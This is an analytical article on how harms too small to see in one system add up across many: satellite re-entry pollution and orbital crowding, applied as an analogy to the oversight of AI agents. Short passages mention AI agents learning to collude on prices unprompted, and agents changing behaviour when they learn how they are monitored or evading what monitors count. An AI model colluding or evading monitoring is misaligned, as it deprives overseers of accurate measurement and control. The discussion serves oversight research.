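# Detecting harms that appear only when many autonomous systems are deployed

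## How systems that are harmless singly can do harm together

Operators usually dispose of a satellite in low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 km above the ground, by lowering it until the air drags it down and it burns up on re-entry. This is close to harmless for a single satellite. SpaceX steers its Starlink internet satellites toward open ocean as they come down. It expects only about 5 percent of a satellite's mass to survive the fall, in very small fragments, according to Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting*.

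Satellite re-entries are becoming routine. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted 1,200 intact satellites and rocket stages re-entering in 2025. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell expects about 30,000 satellites in the lower orbits once companies have launched their planned fleets, with each satellite replaced every five years. That comes to 6,000 re-entries a year, or about sixteen a day. (McDowell gives a figure of five a day in Advanced Television's *Starlinks falling to Earth every day* (2025), but this does not follow from the other two numbers.) Nobody yet knows what burn-ups at that rate do to the upper atmosphere. One worry is that aluminium oxide from the satellites will slow the recovery of the ozone layer. Pultarova (2026), in *2 satellites just burned up in Earth's atmosphere*, describes a team that chased a falling pair in a private jet to study the pollution.

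A reviewer can examine one satellite carefully and still learn little about the fleet, because the size of the fleet is not a property of the satellite. Autonomous programs raise the same problem. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that AI agents that behave well when tested alone can still take part in harmful group behaviour, such as passing along a false belief until most of the group holds it. Evaluations of single products have a related gap. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators mostly test an AI model and the filters and databases around it separately, and so overlook what the parts do in combination.

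### Terms

A *cumulative harm* is a harm that is negligible for each system but serious for all of them together. Suppose each system does harm e, which is below the threshold at which a reviewer would reject it, and the world can absorb a total harm T. The reviewer approves every system, but the total exceeds T once there are more than T/e systems. If e is a millionth of T, the millionth system brings the total to T, even though it looks identical to the first.

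A *population-level effect* is a change in a whole market, institution, environment or public that nobody could see by examining one system. Cumulative harms often show up as population-level effects, but so do benefits such as lower prices and better coverage.

An *AI agent* is a program built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results with little human direction. Much of computer science uses the term more broadly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "agent" for active software of any kind, even a program that controls the temperature of a heating system.

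*Pre-deployment review* means any test, licence or assessment that someone completes before releasing or launching a system. Examples include satellite licences and safety tests of new models.

### Four ways a total forms

In the simplest case, the effects add up. If each of N systems puts a load e on something they share, the total load is N × e (when the loads differ, e is their average). Each satellite leaves a little metal in the upper atmosphere, so ten thousand leave ten thousand times as much. If an AI agent files an extra appeal with a benefits office, it takes up five minutes of a clerk's time, and a million such appeals take up about 83,000 hours. Risks also add up. ESA considers the danger from falling debris to any one person extremely low, but it expects the total number of casualties to grow with the number of re-entries unless designs get safer.

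The load here grows in proportion to N, but the harm may not. An office that can handle 1,000 appeals a day keeps up with 900 or 990, but at 1,100 its backlog grows by 100 every day. An overseer who tracked only the backlog would notice nothing until appeals exceeded the office's capacity, while one who tracked the number of appeals would see it approaching that limit.

Other harms occur only when two systems interact. Two satellites on crossing orbits may collide, and two AI agents setting prices in one market may end up keeping them high. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents learned to divide a market between them although nobody had told them to collude. N systems make N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many systems make roughly a hundred times as many pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and ten thousand make about 50 million.

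That formula gives an upper limit, because some pairs never interact, such as satellites at well-separated heights or agents with no channel between them. If each system only ever deals with k others, the number of interacting pairs is Nk/2, which is proportional to N. ESA (2025) reports that the events that trigger collision-avoidance procedures increase every year, but loose debris accounts for part of the increase, so the trend is not a clean test of the formula. It does suggest that crowding matters as well as the number of systems, and an operator can reduce crowding without removing any systems. SpaceX is doing this during 2026 by moving satellites from around 550 km down to 480 km, where it expects less crowding.

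Failures can also coincide because many systems contain the same part. In 2024 SpaceX found a common fault in some of its first-generation satellites and brought down 406 of them in response, Engadget reports. Ten thousand AI agents built on one model could all misread the same unusual invoice on the same morning. Such systems may fail no more often on average than systems that fail independently, but many of them fail at once. Adding more systems with the same part makes a shared failure larger without making it more likely. Buying from several suppliers helps only if their products fail at different times. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) lists the failure of one widely adopted model and the simultaneous failure of several models as separate sources of risk to society.

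The last way is feedback, in which systems change the conditions other systems operate in. A collision in orbit creates debris, which makes further collisions more likely. Engineers call a runaway chain of these collisions Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, who described it in 1978. On a shared news feed, an AI agent may promote a story because other agents have already promoted it.

Feedback is hard to judge from early experience because its effects can grow slowly at first and then steeply. Suppose each event sets off r further events on average. One event then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … events, which equals 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. That is two events when r is 0.5, ten when r is 0.9 and a hundred when r is 0.99. At r = 1 the sum has no limit, and the chain stops only when it runs out of things to hit. If r rises as the population gets denser, adding a thousand systems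 may have almost no effect early on and a large one later. Real debris is more complicated, since r changes as the debris spreads and decays, and the process ESA describes takes centuries. But ESA does expect collisions among the objects already in low orbit to add to the debris even if nobody launches anything again. With feedback, then, harm may keep growing after N stops growing, whereas a load that simply adds up would stop growing too.

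Real cases combine these mechanisms. *The Nature of Cumulative Impacts on Biotic Diversity of Wetlands Vertebrates* examines how many small changes to a landscape affect its animals. It describes similar actions that multiply each other's effects, effects that appear only after long delays, and scattered changes whose effects concentrate in one place. Delay is probably the worst for an overseer, because the number of deployed systems can keep growing for years after it is large enough to cause harm.

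### Small decisions

Choices that are reasonable one at a time can add up to a result that the people making them regret. Alfred Kahn named this problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). The standard example is the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York, where Kahn was an economist at Cornell University. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only way to reach Ithaca that worked in all weather. People took the car, the bus or the plane when they could, and the railway earned too little to continue. It closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. No traveller had acted foolishly, but each had chosen only how to make one trip, and the decision about whether to keep the train fell to the railway alone.

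If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market adds those choices up into one large outcome X, the same hundred people might or might not have voted for X. Kahn's general point is only that their small choices are poor evidence either way.

William Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) extended the argument from markets to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Odum points out that no one planned this. Owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time, and no one ever decided whether the coast should keep its marshes. Canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, also added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades in the same way. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, which is plausible, though he offers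 no survey evidence.

Odum's version is closer to the oversight of machines than Kahn's, because it concerns officials who decide case by case as well as customers who buy. Odum also explained that officials keep deciding this way because ruling on one tract of land is easier, and politically safer, than planning for a coast. Odum recommended stronger decision-making at the higher levels of government and at least a few scientists who study whole systems, but was not hopeful about getting either.

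The comparison with marshes is too gloomy in one respect, because some of the totals are planned. A *megaconstellation* is a fleet of thousands of satellites or more that one operator runs as a single network, and someone plans its size. SpaceX has applied to the US Federal Communications Commission to launch a million satellites as an orbital data centre, so one regulator can consider them all in a single application. A company that releases an AI agent to millions of customers likewise has some idea of the number it hopes for. But nobody plans the total across all operators, and in that respect the situation is much like the one on Odum's coast.

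### Sums and collective harms

Hacker and colleagues also distinguish harms that simply add up from harms that a society suffers as a whole. Their example is hallucination, when an AI model confidently states something false. A wrong birthday is a small harm to one person. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, the harm was grave, but still to one person. Many such cases together form an aggregate harm, which could in principle be repaired by correcting each one. But if people stop trusting sources of information in general, including evidence in court, correcting every false statement would not restore that trust, and even people about whom no model ever said anything false would be worse off. Hacker and colleagues call this a collective harm, one that exceeds the sum of the individual impacts.

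They spend only a few lines on the distinction between aggregated and collective harms and give no test for applying it. The distinction matters in practice because aggregated harms tend to leave victims who can complain or sue, so a regulator who collects complaints will eventually notice them. A collective harm may leave nobody with a complaint large enough to be worth making. A sceptic could reply that lost trust is also a sum of many small losses to many people, which nobody has counted. That may be right, but the practical difference would remain.

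Whether a harm is collective also doesn't depend on which of the four ways the total forms. Simple addition can produce a collective harm, as it would if metal from satellites thinned the ozone layer, which everyone shares. A shared fault that makes ten thousand agents each overpay an invoice causes ten thousand separate losses, and each customer can claim for its own.

### Benefits add up too

A single satellite in low orbit passes overhead in minutes and is nearly useless for internet service. Thousands of them connect places where EarthSky says ground service is "unreliable, unavailable or expensive". So the benefit, like the harm, appears only with many satellites, and an overseer who measured only harms would restrict systems that do more good than damage. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar balance for AI, which could do a lot to cut emissions but at present mostly increases the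 demand for energy.

The net effect of all the systems together can be positive even when adding another makes things worse, so it matters which effect is measured. Suppose each system brings a benefit b, and each pair of systems causes an average harm c. The net effect of N systems is then roughly bN − cN²/2, which is greatest when N is about b/c and stays positive until N reaches about 2b/c. Between those two numbers, the systems still do more good than harm, but each additional one reduces the net benefit. An operator who adds a system gets most of its benefit, while most of the harm falls on others, so operators left to themselves will tend to deploy more than the best number.

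Offsetting losses against gains has limits, because the people who gain may not be the people who lose, and some losses are permanent. The comparison also has to cover the whole system. Darius and colleagues warn that good behaviour by the components does not always produce a good result for the system, nor does bad behaviour always produce a bad one.

The overseer's work starts with satellite fleets, because each satellite passed its review and researchers are now measuring what the fleets do. For AI agents, the overseer first names the combined effects to watch for, both those that add up and those that come from agents interacting or failing together. Pre-deployment review comes next, and will catch some of these effects and miss others. After release, somebody has to count the agents and record what they do, since almost every total above depends on their number, N. With that count and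 a *baseline*, the measured state of affairs before the agents arrived in numbers, the overseer can detect a change in the population and trace its cause. The overseer can then turn to limits and ask how much voluntary guidelines can achieve, what measured value should trigger a restriction, and who has the power to cap the total.

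## The satellite case: metal in the upper atmosphere and crowded orbits

In 1994, researchers concluded that aluminium from re-entering satellites had a negligible effect on the ozone layer, though they added that much larger amounts could matter. Trackers were then following about 7,000 objects in orbit, roughly a fifth of the number in 2023. Ferreira, Huang and colleagues (2024) recount this history and re-examine the question in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry*. The 1994 conclusion may well have been right at the time, but it depended on the number of satellites. In *Satellite mega-constellations create risks in Low Earth Orbit*, Boley and Byers (2021) warned that re-entries from a single fleet, Starlink, could put more aluminium into the upper atmosphere than meteoroids do.

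### How a satellite becomes aluminium oxide

A satellite coming out of low orbit runs into thickening air at several kilometres per second. The air in front of it heats up enough to melt and vaporise its aluminium frame, a process called ablation. Oxygen molecules strike the hot metal, split apart and bond with aluminium atoms, forming clusters a few billionths of a metre across. These clusters stick to each other and to the fine smoke that meteors leave behind, then sink from the mesosphere, about 50 to 85 km up, into the stratosphere below, which holds 90 percent of the world's ozone.

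Nobody has weighed the oxide from a burning satellite, so Ferreira and colleagues estimated its mass by simulating the reaction atom by atom. They fired 176 oxygen atoms, bound in pairs, at a slab of 1,360 aluminium atoms heated to about 1,900 °C. They chose those numbers to match the ratio of oxygen to metal for a satellite burning for 90 seconds at a height of 86 km. The oxygen ran out with 68 percent of the aluminium still unreacted. Scaled up to a 250-kg satellite containing 75 kg of aluminium, the result is that 24 kg of the metal oxidises, forming 29.8 kg of oxide clusters, and the other 51 kg comes off as plain aluminium.

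The widely repeated figure of 30 kg covers only the burn. Ferreira and colleagues expect the surfaces of the leftover metal to oxidise on the way down. If all 75 kg turned into ordinary aluminium oxide, or alumina, it would produce about 142 kg of the oxide.

They applied the 30-kg result to ESA's re-entry records and estimated that satellites released 16.6 tonnes of oxide in 2022, up from 2.1 tonnes in 2016. For the megaconstellation era, they assumed that 3,200 tonnes of satellites would re-enter each year, which gives 363 tonnes of oxide. That assumption is the top of a forecast range that starts at 800 tonnes, where the same method would give about 90 tonnes of oxide.

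A rough sum reproduces the higher figure. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2022 that low orbit could hold more than 60,000 satellites by 2040, each lasting about five years:

- 60,000 satellites ÷ 5 years = 12,000 re-entries a year
- 12,000 re-entries × 30 kg = 360,000 kg, or 360 tonnes a year

The agreement is not independent confirmation, because 3,200 tonnes of 250-kg satellites is 12,800 satellites, nearly the same number. SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026) reports that SpaceX brought down 260 Starlinks in the six months to May 2026. That is between one and two a day, far below the 33 a day implied by the calculation above.

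### Why another estimate is nearly thirty times higher

Chris Maloney and three co-authors, working with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), started from the same 60,000 satellites and simulated 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year. Divided among 12,000 re-entries, that is about 830 kg each, more than three times the weight of Ferreira's entire satellite. (The agency's summary, NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025), has one satellite burning up every one to two days. That must be a slip, since it would require each satellite to leave tens of tonnes of alumina.)

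Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. Ferreira and colleagues scaled up from one small satellite and included only the metal that oxidises during the burn. In *Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact* (2025), Maloney's group used a yearly emission of 10,000 tonnes as an input to their simulation and assumed that all of it was aluminium oxide. They chose that figure to be consistent with the expected growth of the fleets and did not calculate it from the chemistry of a burning satellite.

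The size of the satellites also matters. In Ferreira's simulation, a satellite produces 12 percent of its mass as aluminium oxide, so producing 830 kg would take a satellite of about seven tonnes. It would take a satellite of about 1.5 tonnes if all the aluminium eventually oxidised, or around 900 kg if everything that vaporised counted as aluminium oxide. Newer Starlinks are larger than the early ones, so 10,000 tonnes is a reasonable scenario for the total vapour from a heavy fleet. For aluminium oxide alone, 10,000 tonnes looks high and 360 tonnes looks low.

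The two groups also compare their totals with different natural amounts. Meteoroids bring in about 11,750 tonnes of material a year, which Maloney's 10,000 tonnes would rival. Only about 141 tonnes of that material is aluminium, and Ferreira and colleagues compare their 912 tonnes of satellite aluminium with this smaller amount, which is how they arrive at 646 percent above the natural level.

### What the particles might do

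Aluminium oxide damages ozone indirectly, by activating chlorine already in the stratosphere. This chlorine comes from CFCs, the refrigerants and spray gases that governments agreed to phase out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Most of it is held in stable compounds that don't react with ozone. When these compounds meet on the surface of an aluminium oxide particle, a small share of them, about 2 percent in laboratory work that Ferreira and colleagues cite, turn into reactive forms. Reactive chlorine breaks up ozone molecules without being used up, so it can go on to break up more. The particle isn't used up either, and according to AGU's *Satellite "megaconstellations" may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole* (2024), it can keep promoting the reaction for decades. A few hundred tonnes of aluminium oxide could therefore have a larger effect on ozone than their weight suggests.

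Ferreira and colleagues did not calculate how much ozone would be lost. As Brown (2026) explains in *The world banned CFCs*, the surface chemistry is established and the production of alumina is modelled, but nobody has measured satellites reversing the ozone layer's recovery.

Maloney's group simulated how alumina affects temperature and wind. They varied the particle size and the latitude of release, then tracked where the alumina went and how much infrared energy it absorbed. Between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes built up in the stratosphere, mostly away from the tropics. Parts of the upper atmosphere near the South Pole warmed by about 1.5 °C. The polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses cold air over the pole in winter, slowed by about 10 percent, and the spring ozone hole became weaker.

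In that simulation, the satellites helped the ozone layer. Maloney called the work a "baby step" and hopes to repeat it with chemistry included. The warming and the chlorine reactions have opposite effects on the Antarctic ozone hole, and no one has yet modeled both together using measured particles. It is uncertain whether the net effect would be to enlarge or shrink the hole.

The shock wave from re-entry also heats the air enough to form nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone too. *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions* estimates the loss at 0.005 percent of stratospheric ozone for 185 objects that re-entered in 2019, or about 0.01 percent for all 351 that year. An earlier group calculated a 0.5 percent loss from 100,000 re-entries. Scaled in proportion to 12,000 re-entries a year, the two results give about 0.3 percent and 0.06 percent, though the scaling is crude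 and the objects differ in size. For comparison, ozone fell by about 7 percent a decade at the heights where CFCs did most of their damage. A loss of a few tenths of a percent would be hard to detect in the ozone record. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* omits these gases for lack of data.

Researchers also disagree about timing. Ferreira and colleagues calculated that a cluster takes up to 30 years to sink from 86 km to 40 km, where the chlorine reactions become important. If so, today's re-entries would do their damage in the 2050s. But their calculation let the particles fall under gravity alone, without large-scale winds or the clumping of small particles into bigger ones. Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues (2023), in *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, used a three-dimensional simulation with winds and found material collecting between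 15 and 30 km within months. They also put the burning of spacecraft lower, between 40 and 70 km. The shorter time seems more likely, and it would give an overseer earlier warning but still no quick way to clean up.

### What instruments have found

Murphy's team sampled particles directly, which gave them better evidence than a simulation. In February and March 2023 they flew a NASA research aircraft out of Fairbanks, Alaska, at heights of up to 19 km. They chose the place and season because air from much higher up sinks over the poles in winter. An instrument on board vaporised more than 500,000 airborne particles one at a time with a laser and recorded the elements in each.

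Most particles at that height are droplets of sulphuric acid, and about half of these contain metal from meteors. The team therefore had to distinguish satellite aluminium from meteor aluminium. Meteors supply sodium, magnesium, iron and other metals in very steady proportions, so a particle with far too much aluminium for its iron stands out. Such particles had no matching excess of sodium, which is rarely used in spacecraft, but they had extra copper. The ratio of copper to aluminium was about 0.12, close to the 0.1 expected from an inventory of re-entering hardware. More than 200 particles contained niobium, and their ratio of niobium to hafnium matched C-103, an alloy used in certain rocket nozzles.

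About 20 percent of the particles with meteoric iron also carried the extra aluminium. Roughly half of all the acid droplets contain such iron, so the team estimated that 10 percent (plus or minus 7 percentage points) of the droplets larger than 120 nanometres contain spacecraft metal.

That 10 percent includes rocket stages, and the team's older samples showed a similar ratio of copper to aluminium as far back as 1998, two decades before the first Starlink, so the figure does not measure pollution from megaconstellations. The recent samples contain more lithium relative to aluminium, probably because builders now use more lithium alloys and batteries. So the makeup of the pollution is changing with the hardware, but Murphy and colleagues could not say how much of the total came from any one fleet. A deliberately added marker might make that possible. The team calculates that its instrument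 could detect a suitable new metal at under 100 kg a year worldwide.

The measurements also suggest that Ferreira understated spacecraft aluminium relative to natural aluminium for 2022, when satellites were estimated to add 29.5 percent to the natural amount. Murphy and colleagues found that at least 70 percent of the aluminium was in particles with a spacecraft signature. Rocket stages, which Ferreira excluded, explain part of the difference. The rest arises because most meteoric aluminium never vaporises. Of the roughly 130 tonnes that arrive each year, only about 20 tonnes vaporise, compared with about 210 tonnes from spacecraft.

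None of this is evidence of damage. Murphy and colleagues identified no definite consequences, though they list possible ones, such as changes in how ice forms in polar clouds. They also could not tell whether the aluminium is still an oxide after weeks in concentrated acid, because their instrument mostly detects the metal and not the compound. This is a problem for the ozone argument, which depends on reactions at an alumina surface. FODNews' *New Research* (2026) presents an eightfold increase in stratospheric aluminium oxide as something that researchers documented, but Ferreira's team calculated that increase from lists of re-entries.

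Researchers at the Leibniz Institute for Atmospheric Physics in Kühlungsborn, Germany, were the first to link a plume to a particular re-entry. They used a lidar, which sends up laser light and records what comes back. Physics World's *Rocket re-entry pollutes the upper atmosphere* explains that they tuned it to a wavelength at which lithium atoms glow. Shortly after midnight on 20 February 2025, the signal from about 96 km up rose tenfold.

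The upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket had come down out of control about 20 hours earlier. In *Measurement of a lithium plume from the uncontrolled re-entry*, Wing, Gerding and Plane (2026) used winds from a weather model to trace the air over Germany back to the rocket's path west of Ireland. They also checked magnetic and ionospheric conditions and found no natural explanation. The amounts of lithium make the attribution more plausible. According to FODNews, one upper stage contains 30 kg and all the world's meteors supply 80 g a day, so the rocket carried about a year's natural supply.

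Wing and colleagues had unusually good conditions because the object was a single large rocket stage with a known path, and lithium is rare at that height. One satellite among thirty-three a day would be much harder to single out. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers warn that this method cannot detect some of the material because it changes chemically on the way down.

Researchers have started to plan the missing measurements. AIRL Working Group's *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026), published in June, is a white paper from an international group of scientists set up in 2023. The group considers the following poorly understood:

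- how emissions from launches and re-entries spread through the atmosphere
- how the particles change, physically and chemically, after release
- how they absorb and reflect radiation
- where they finally land, and whether they are toxic there

It proposes to fly aircraft through launch plumes, collect particles with balloons and sounding rockets, put sensors on re-entering vehicles, and heat spacecraft materials in ground facilities to find out when they vaporise. Modellers would then replace assumptions with the results. The group asks for 6 to 8 million euros over one to two years, a very small amount compared with the cost of a megaconstellation.

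The group also notes that current rules and standards favour satellites that burn up completely, because falling fragments could hurt someone. These designs put more metal into the air, but someone who reviewed only the risk from fragments would see them as a pure improvement.

### Why close approaches grow with the square

The orbital problem is easier to calculate. In a simple model, N satellites move at random through a shell of volume V, a layer of space a few tens of kilometres thick around the Earth. Two satellites make a close approach when they pass within a distance d of each other. In a time t, a satellite moving at speed v relative to the others sweeps out a tube with cross-section A = πd² and volume Avt. This tube contains on average NAvt/V other satellites.

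Each of the N satellites sweeps out such a tube, so multiply by N. Then halve the result, because every approach involves two satellites. The number of close approaches per unit of time is

N²Av / 2V

Only N in this expression depends on the size of the fleet. If no satellites steer, having eight times as many in the same shell therefore leads to 64 times as many close approaches. Each satellite has only eight times as many, so its own record would understate the increase across the shell.

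*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for the busiest Starlink shell, near 550 km. The paper's densities imply about 3,600 satellites in a layer 30 km thick, approaching each other at around 10 km per second. Without steering, two satellites would pass within 10 metres of each other about once every 11 days. With eight times as many satellites, such a pass would happen about every four hours.

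Satellites don't move at random, and operators arrange their fleets to keep them apart. To see how much this matters, Thiele and colleagues also ran a simulation from the actual orbits of June 2025, with no steering. The formula, which assumes random motion, gives a pass within 1 km somewhere in low orbit every 36 seconds, and the simulation gave one every 44 seconds. For passes within 100 metres, the formula gives one every 60 minutes, and the simulation gave one every 42 minutes. Random motion seems a good enough assumption for counting approaches, though the 100-metre check used only a single run.

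The quadratic increase applies when a fleet grows within a fixed shell. Spreading satellites over more shells raises the volume V and slows that increase. When two operators share a shell, fleets of N and M satellites also have N × M pairs between them, and neither operator controls both numbers.

### Dodging

Starlink satellites fire their thrusters automatically when the estimated chance of a collision passes a threshold, and SpaceX reports the number of manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months.

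| Six months to | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), the third from Thiele and colleagues, and the last from SpaceX's filing (2026). The near-tripling at the start is misleading. De Selding reports in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX tightened its threshold for maneuvering in that period, so its satellites began avoiding objects they would previously have ignored. They now maneuver when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000.

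The last two rows make a fairer comparison. Manoeuvres rose by 39 percent. SpaceX also reports the average number per satellite, which implies fleets of about 8,300 and 9,800, an increase of 19 percent. Squaring that growth factor of 1.19 gives a predicted rise of about 42 percent, close to the actual one. The match is probably partly luck. The averages are rounded, two periods are too few to show a trend, and the ten objects that Starlinks avoided most often all belonged to other operators, whose fleets are growing too.

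Each manoeuvre to avoid a collision still leaves a small risk of one. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), the space-debris researcher Hugh Lewis estimates this residual risk at about one in a million per manoeuvre and expects the fleet to complete its millionth manoeuvre as early as June 2027. At that rate, the probability of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is 63 percent. But the result depends heavily on the residual risk, which nobody observes directly. If the risk is one in ten million, the probability falls to about 10 percent. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space-safety association, complains in the same article that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because the predictions are so uncertain.

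SpaceX also lists the times when a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. There were 22 in the latest six months, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, the prediction of the other object's position was late or poor, and five of those involved newly launched payloads that trackers had not yet properly screened. The other three happened when Space-Track, the website the US military uses to distribute collision warnings, was briefly down. SpaceX attributes none of the 22 to a fault in the Starlink satellite itself.

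The collisions that people feared have not happened. O'Callaghan, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America* in late 2025, found no collision among 8,300 Starlinks. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an earlier doubter, told him that it had gone "perhaps better than we feared". Thiele and colleagues, whose latest figures run to May 2026, credit active management with preventing any recent major collision between satellites. FODNews' *TIME Investigation* counts two Starlinks that broke apart within four months, the second in March 2026, but a satellite can break apart without hitting another.

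This record is good evidence that automatic steering works at 8,000 satellites, but weaker evidence that the remaining risk is small. Lewis has estimated that a Starlink-sized fleet has a more than 10 percent chance of at least one collision a year, even with safeguards. If the chance were 10 percent, the fleet would still go two years without a collision about 81 percent of the time.

### The CRASH Clock

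Because collisions are too rare to track, Thiele and colleagues measure how much satellites depend on steering to avoid them. Their CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) is the average time until a possible collision if every satellite lost the ability to manoeuvre. They use the catalogue of tracked objects to calculate the density at each height, then add up the rates from the formula above for satellites, rocket bodies and debris. A possible collision means two satellites passing within 10 metres, a satellite and a piece of debris within 5 metres, or two pieces of debris within 10 centimetres.

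The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* stood at 164 days in January 2018, before the megaconstellations, 5.5 days in June 2025, and 2.5 days on 4 May 2026. The value was 6.8 days in both January 2024 and January 2025, so someone who began watching in 2024 could have concluded that the problem had levelled off.

The first version of the paper gave a value of 2.8 days for June 2025, and Gizmodo's *New 'CRASH Clock' Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* spread that number widely. The team changed it to 5.5 days after comments from other specialists. On the current method, the value has more than halved over a year, from 5.5 to 2.5 days. Comparing the new value with the original 2.8 makes the drop look small.

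If the clock reads τ days, meaning the average wait for a possible collision, the chance of at least one within a day is 1 − e^(−1/τ), which is 17 percent for 5.5 days and 33 percent for 2.5. Thiele and colleagues suggest that "danger" begins at 50 percent, or a clock reading of 1.4 days, though they admit the threshold is arbitrary. These probabilities are for low orbit as a whole. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* gives the 17 percent as the risk to the average satellite, which overstates that risk by a factor of thousands.

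Satellites that pass within 10 metres of each other don't necessarily collide, but Thiele and colleagues note that a satellite such as the Starlink V2 mini is about 29 metres long, so two of them tumbling out of control could well touch at that distance. They also give results for a stricter definition that roughly halves the distance for satellites. Under that definition, the clock reads 23 days in June 2025, down from 701 days in 2018. The stricter definition raises the readings fourfold, but the fall since 2018 is about thirtyfold under both definitions, so the trend deserves more trust than any single reading.

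Satellites may never all stop steering at once, but a solar storm in May 2024 came close to the conditions that worry the team. The storm thickened the upper air, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, and predictions of where objects would be became very poor. The clock measures how long operators would have to recover from something worse. Thiele and colleagues are careful to say that it does not measure whether a runaway chain of collisions has begun.

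### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An overseer of AI agents would start with much less information than satellite researchers have. Thiele's team could calculate the clock's 2018 value years later because the public catalogue lists tracked objects by date and orbit. SpaceX's filing lists every satellite it retired and the date. Outsiders can't track agents by their orbits. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in seconds, and a clerk who receives an appeal from one of them may not be able to tell it from an ordinary letter.

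Faster deployment makes this problem worse. Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites to 10,000 in roughly two years, and scientists had time to fly an aircraft, publish, argue and correct themselves. Use of a popular agent could grow by the same proportion between two six-monthly reports. The overseer would need to collect a baseline before release, since there might be no time to do it during the growth.

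Agents should be easier to withdraw than satellites. A Starlink satellite that began its descent on 2 December 2025 re-entered on 8 February, while one that had started a day earlier was still in orbit at the end of May. Satellites also release metal into the upper atmosphere when they re-enter, so a regulator who shrank a fleet to prevent collisions would add to the pollution for a while. Whoever controls the computer an agent runs on can stop it at once, which also stops the load it places on a review queue. But this advantage disappears if users have downloaded the underlying model and run it themselves. Some effects, such as lost trust, would outlast the agents anyway.

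Satellites are more like agents in that both can be changed after release. SpaceX updates its satellites' software in orbit, and the new threshold in 2025 changed the behaviour of thousands of them without any new launches. It also made the record of manoeuvres an unreliable measure of crowding. Developers can change an agent's model, tools or instructions far more often. An overseer who calculates N × e may therefore have an accurate N and still get the wrong result because e has recently changed. The overseer would need a dated log of versions as much as the count.

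Measuring lithium with a lidar doesn't change how the lithium behaves, but an AI agent may read about how it is being monitored and act differently as a result. Its operator may also instruct it to avoid whatever the monitor counts. A fall in the measured effect could then be a real improvement or successful evasion, and the satellite case doesn't show how to distinguish them. Agents are also harder to identify by their traces, because a user can change an agent's writing style with one instruction, while an alloy keeps its ratio of niobium to hafnium even after burning and exposure to acid.

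The collision formula needs the most care when applied to agents, because it assumes that objects meet by chance in a fixed space. Agents meet because someone connects them or because they seek each other out, and the number of interactions could jump when a new marketplace opens. An overseer should measure how that number grows rather than assume it rises with the square of the number of agents, as the formula does for collisions in orbit.

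The researchers' methods for studying a rare or slow harm carry over best. Murphy's team found spacecraft metal in a tenth of the droplets but did not report this as ozone loss. Similarly, if an overseer found that agents wrote a tenth of the appeals in a benefits office, that would show that agents were in use, but the overseer would still have to find out whether anyone waited longer. The manoeuvre counts and the CRASH Clock rose and fell for years while the number of Starlink collisions stayed at zero. A benefits office could keep similar records, such as how often staff correct an agent's filing, or how many days the office could keep up if its filter for duplicate appeals stopped working.

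## Identifying effects that add up across AI systems

An overseer who waits for complaints will learn about most effects late. It is better to start from what AI agents produce and follow each product to whoever has to deal with it. Appeals go to clerks, research papers go to moderators, and bug reports go to the programmers who maintain the software. Each of these is a candidate for a list of effects to watch. For each one, the overseer writes down:

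- the *shared resource*, meaning something many systems draw on or pollute, such as a clerk's working day
- the load one system adds to it
- the resource's capacity
- who would notice strain first

Load and capacity need the same unit, so that the overseer can divide one by the other. Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 appeals a day and people already file 900. If each AI agent files one extra appeal every hundred days, it adds 0.01 a day, and the office reaches its limit at

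(1,000 − 900) ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 agents

If people already file 990, the limit is only 1,000 agents. A 10 percent error in the existing load changes this limit tenfold, so the overseer should measure that load at least as carefully as the agents' contribution.

The people who work closest to the queue usually notice strain first, and they may have no reason to tell an overseer of AI. Sometimes nobody can notice it in the course of their work. For example, researchers had to send up an aircraft to find metal from satellites. The overseer should also note whether the output is useful, since people may want what is causing the load.

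### Papers for arXiv's moderators

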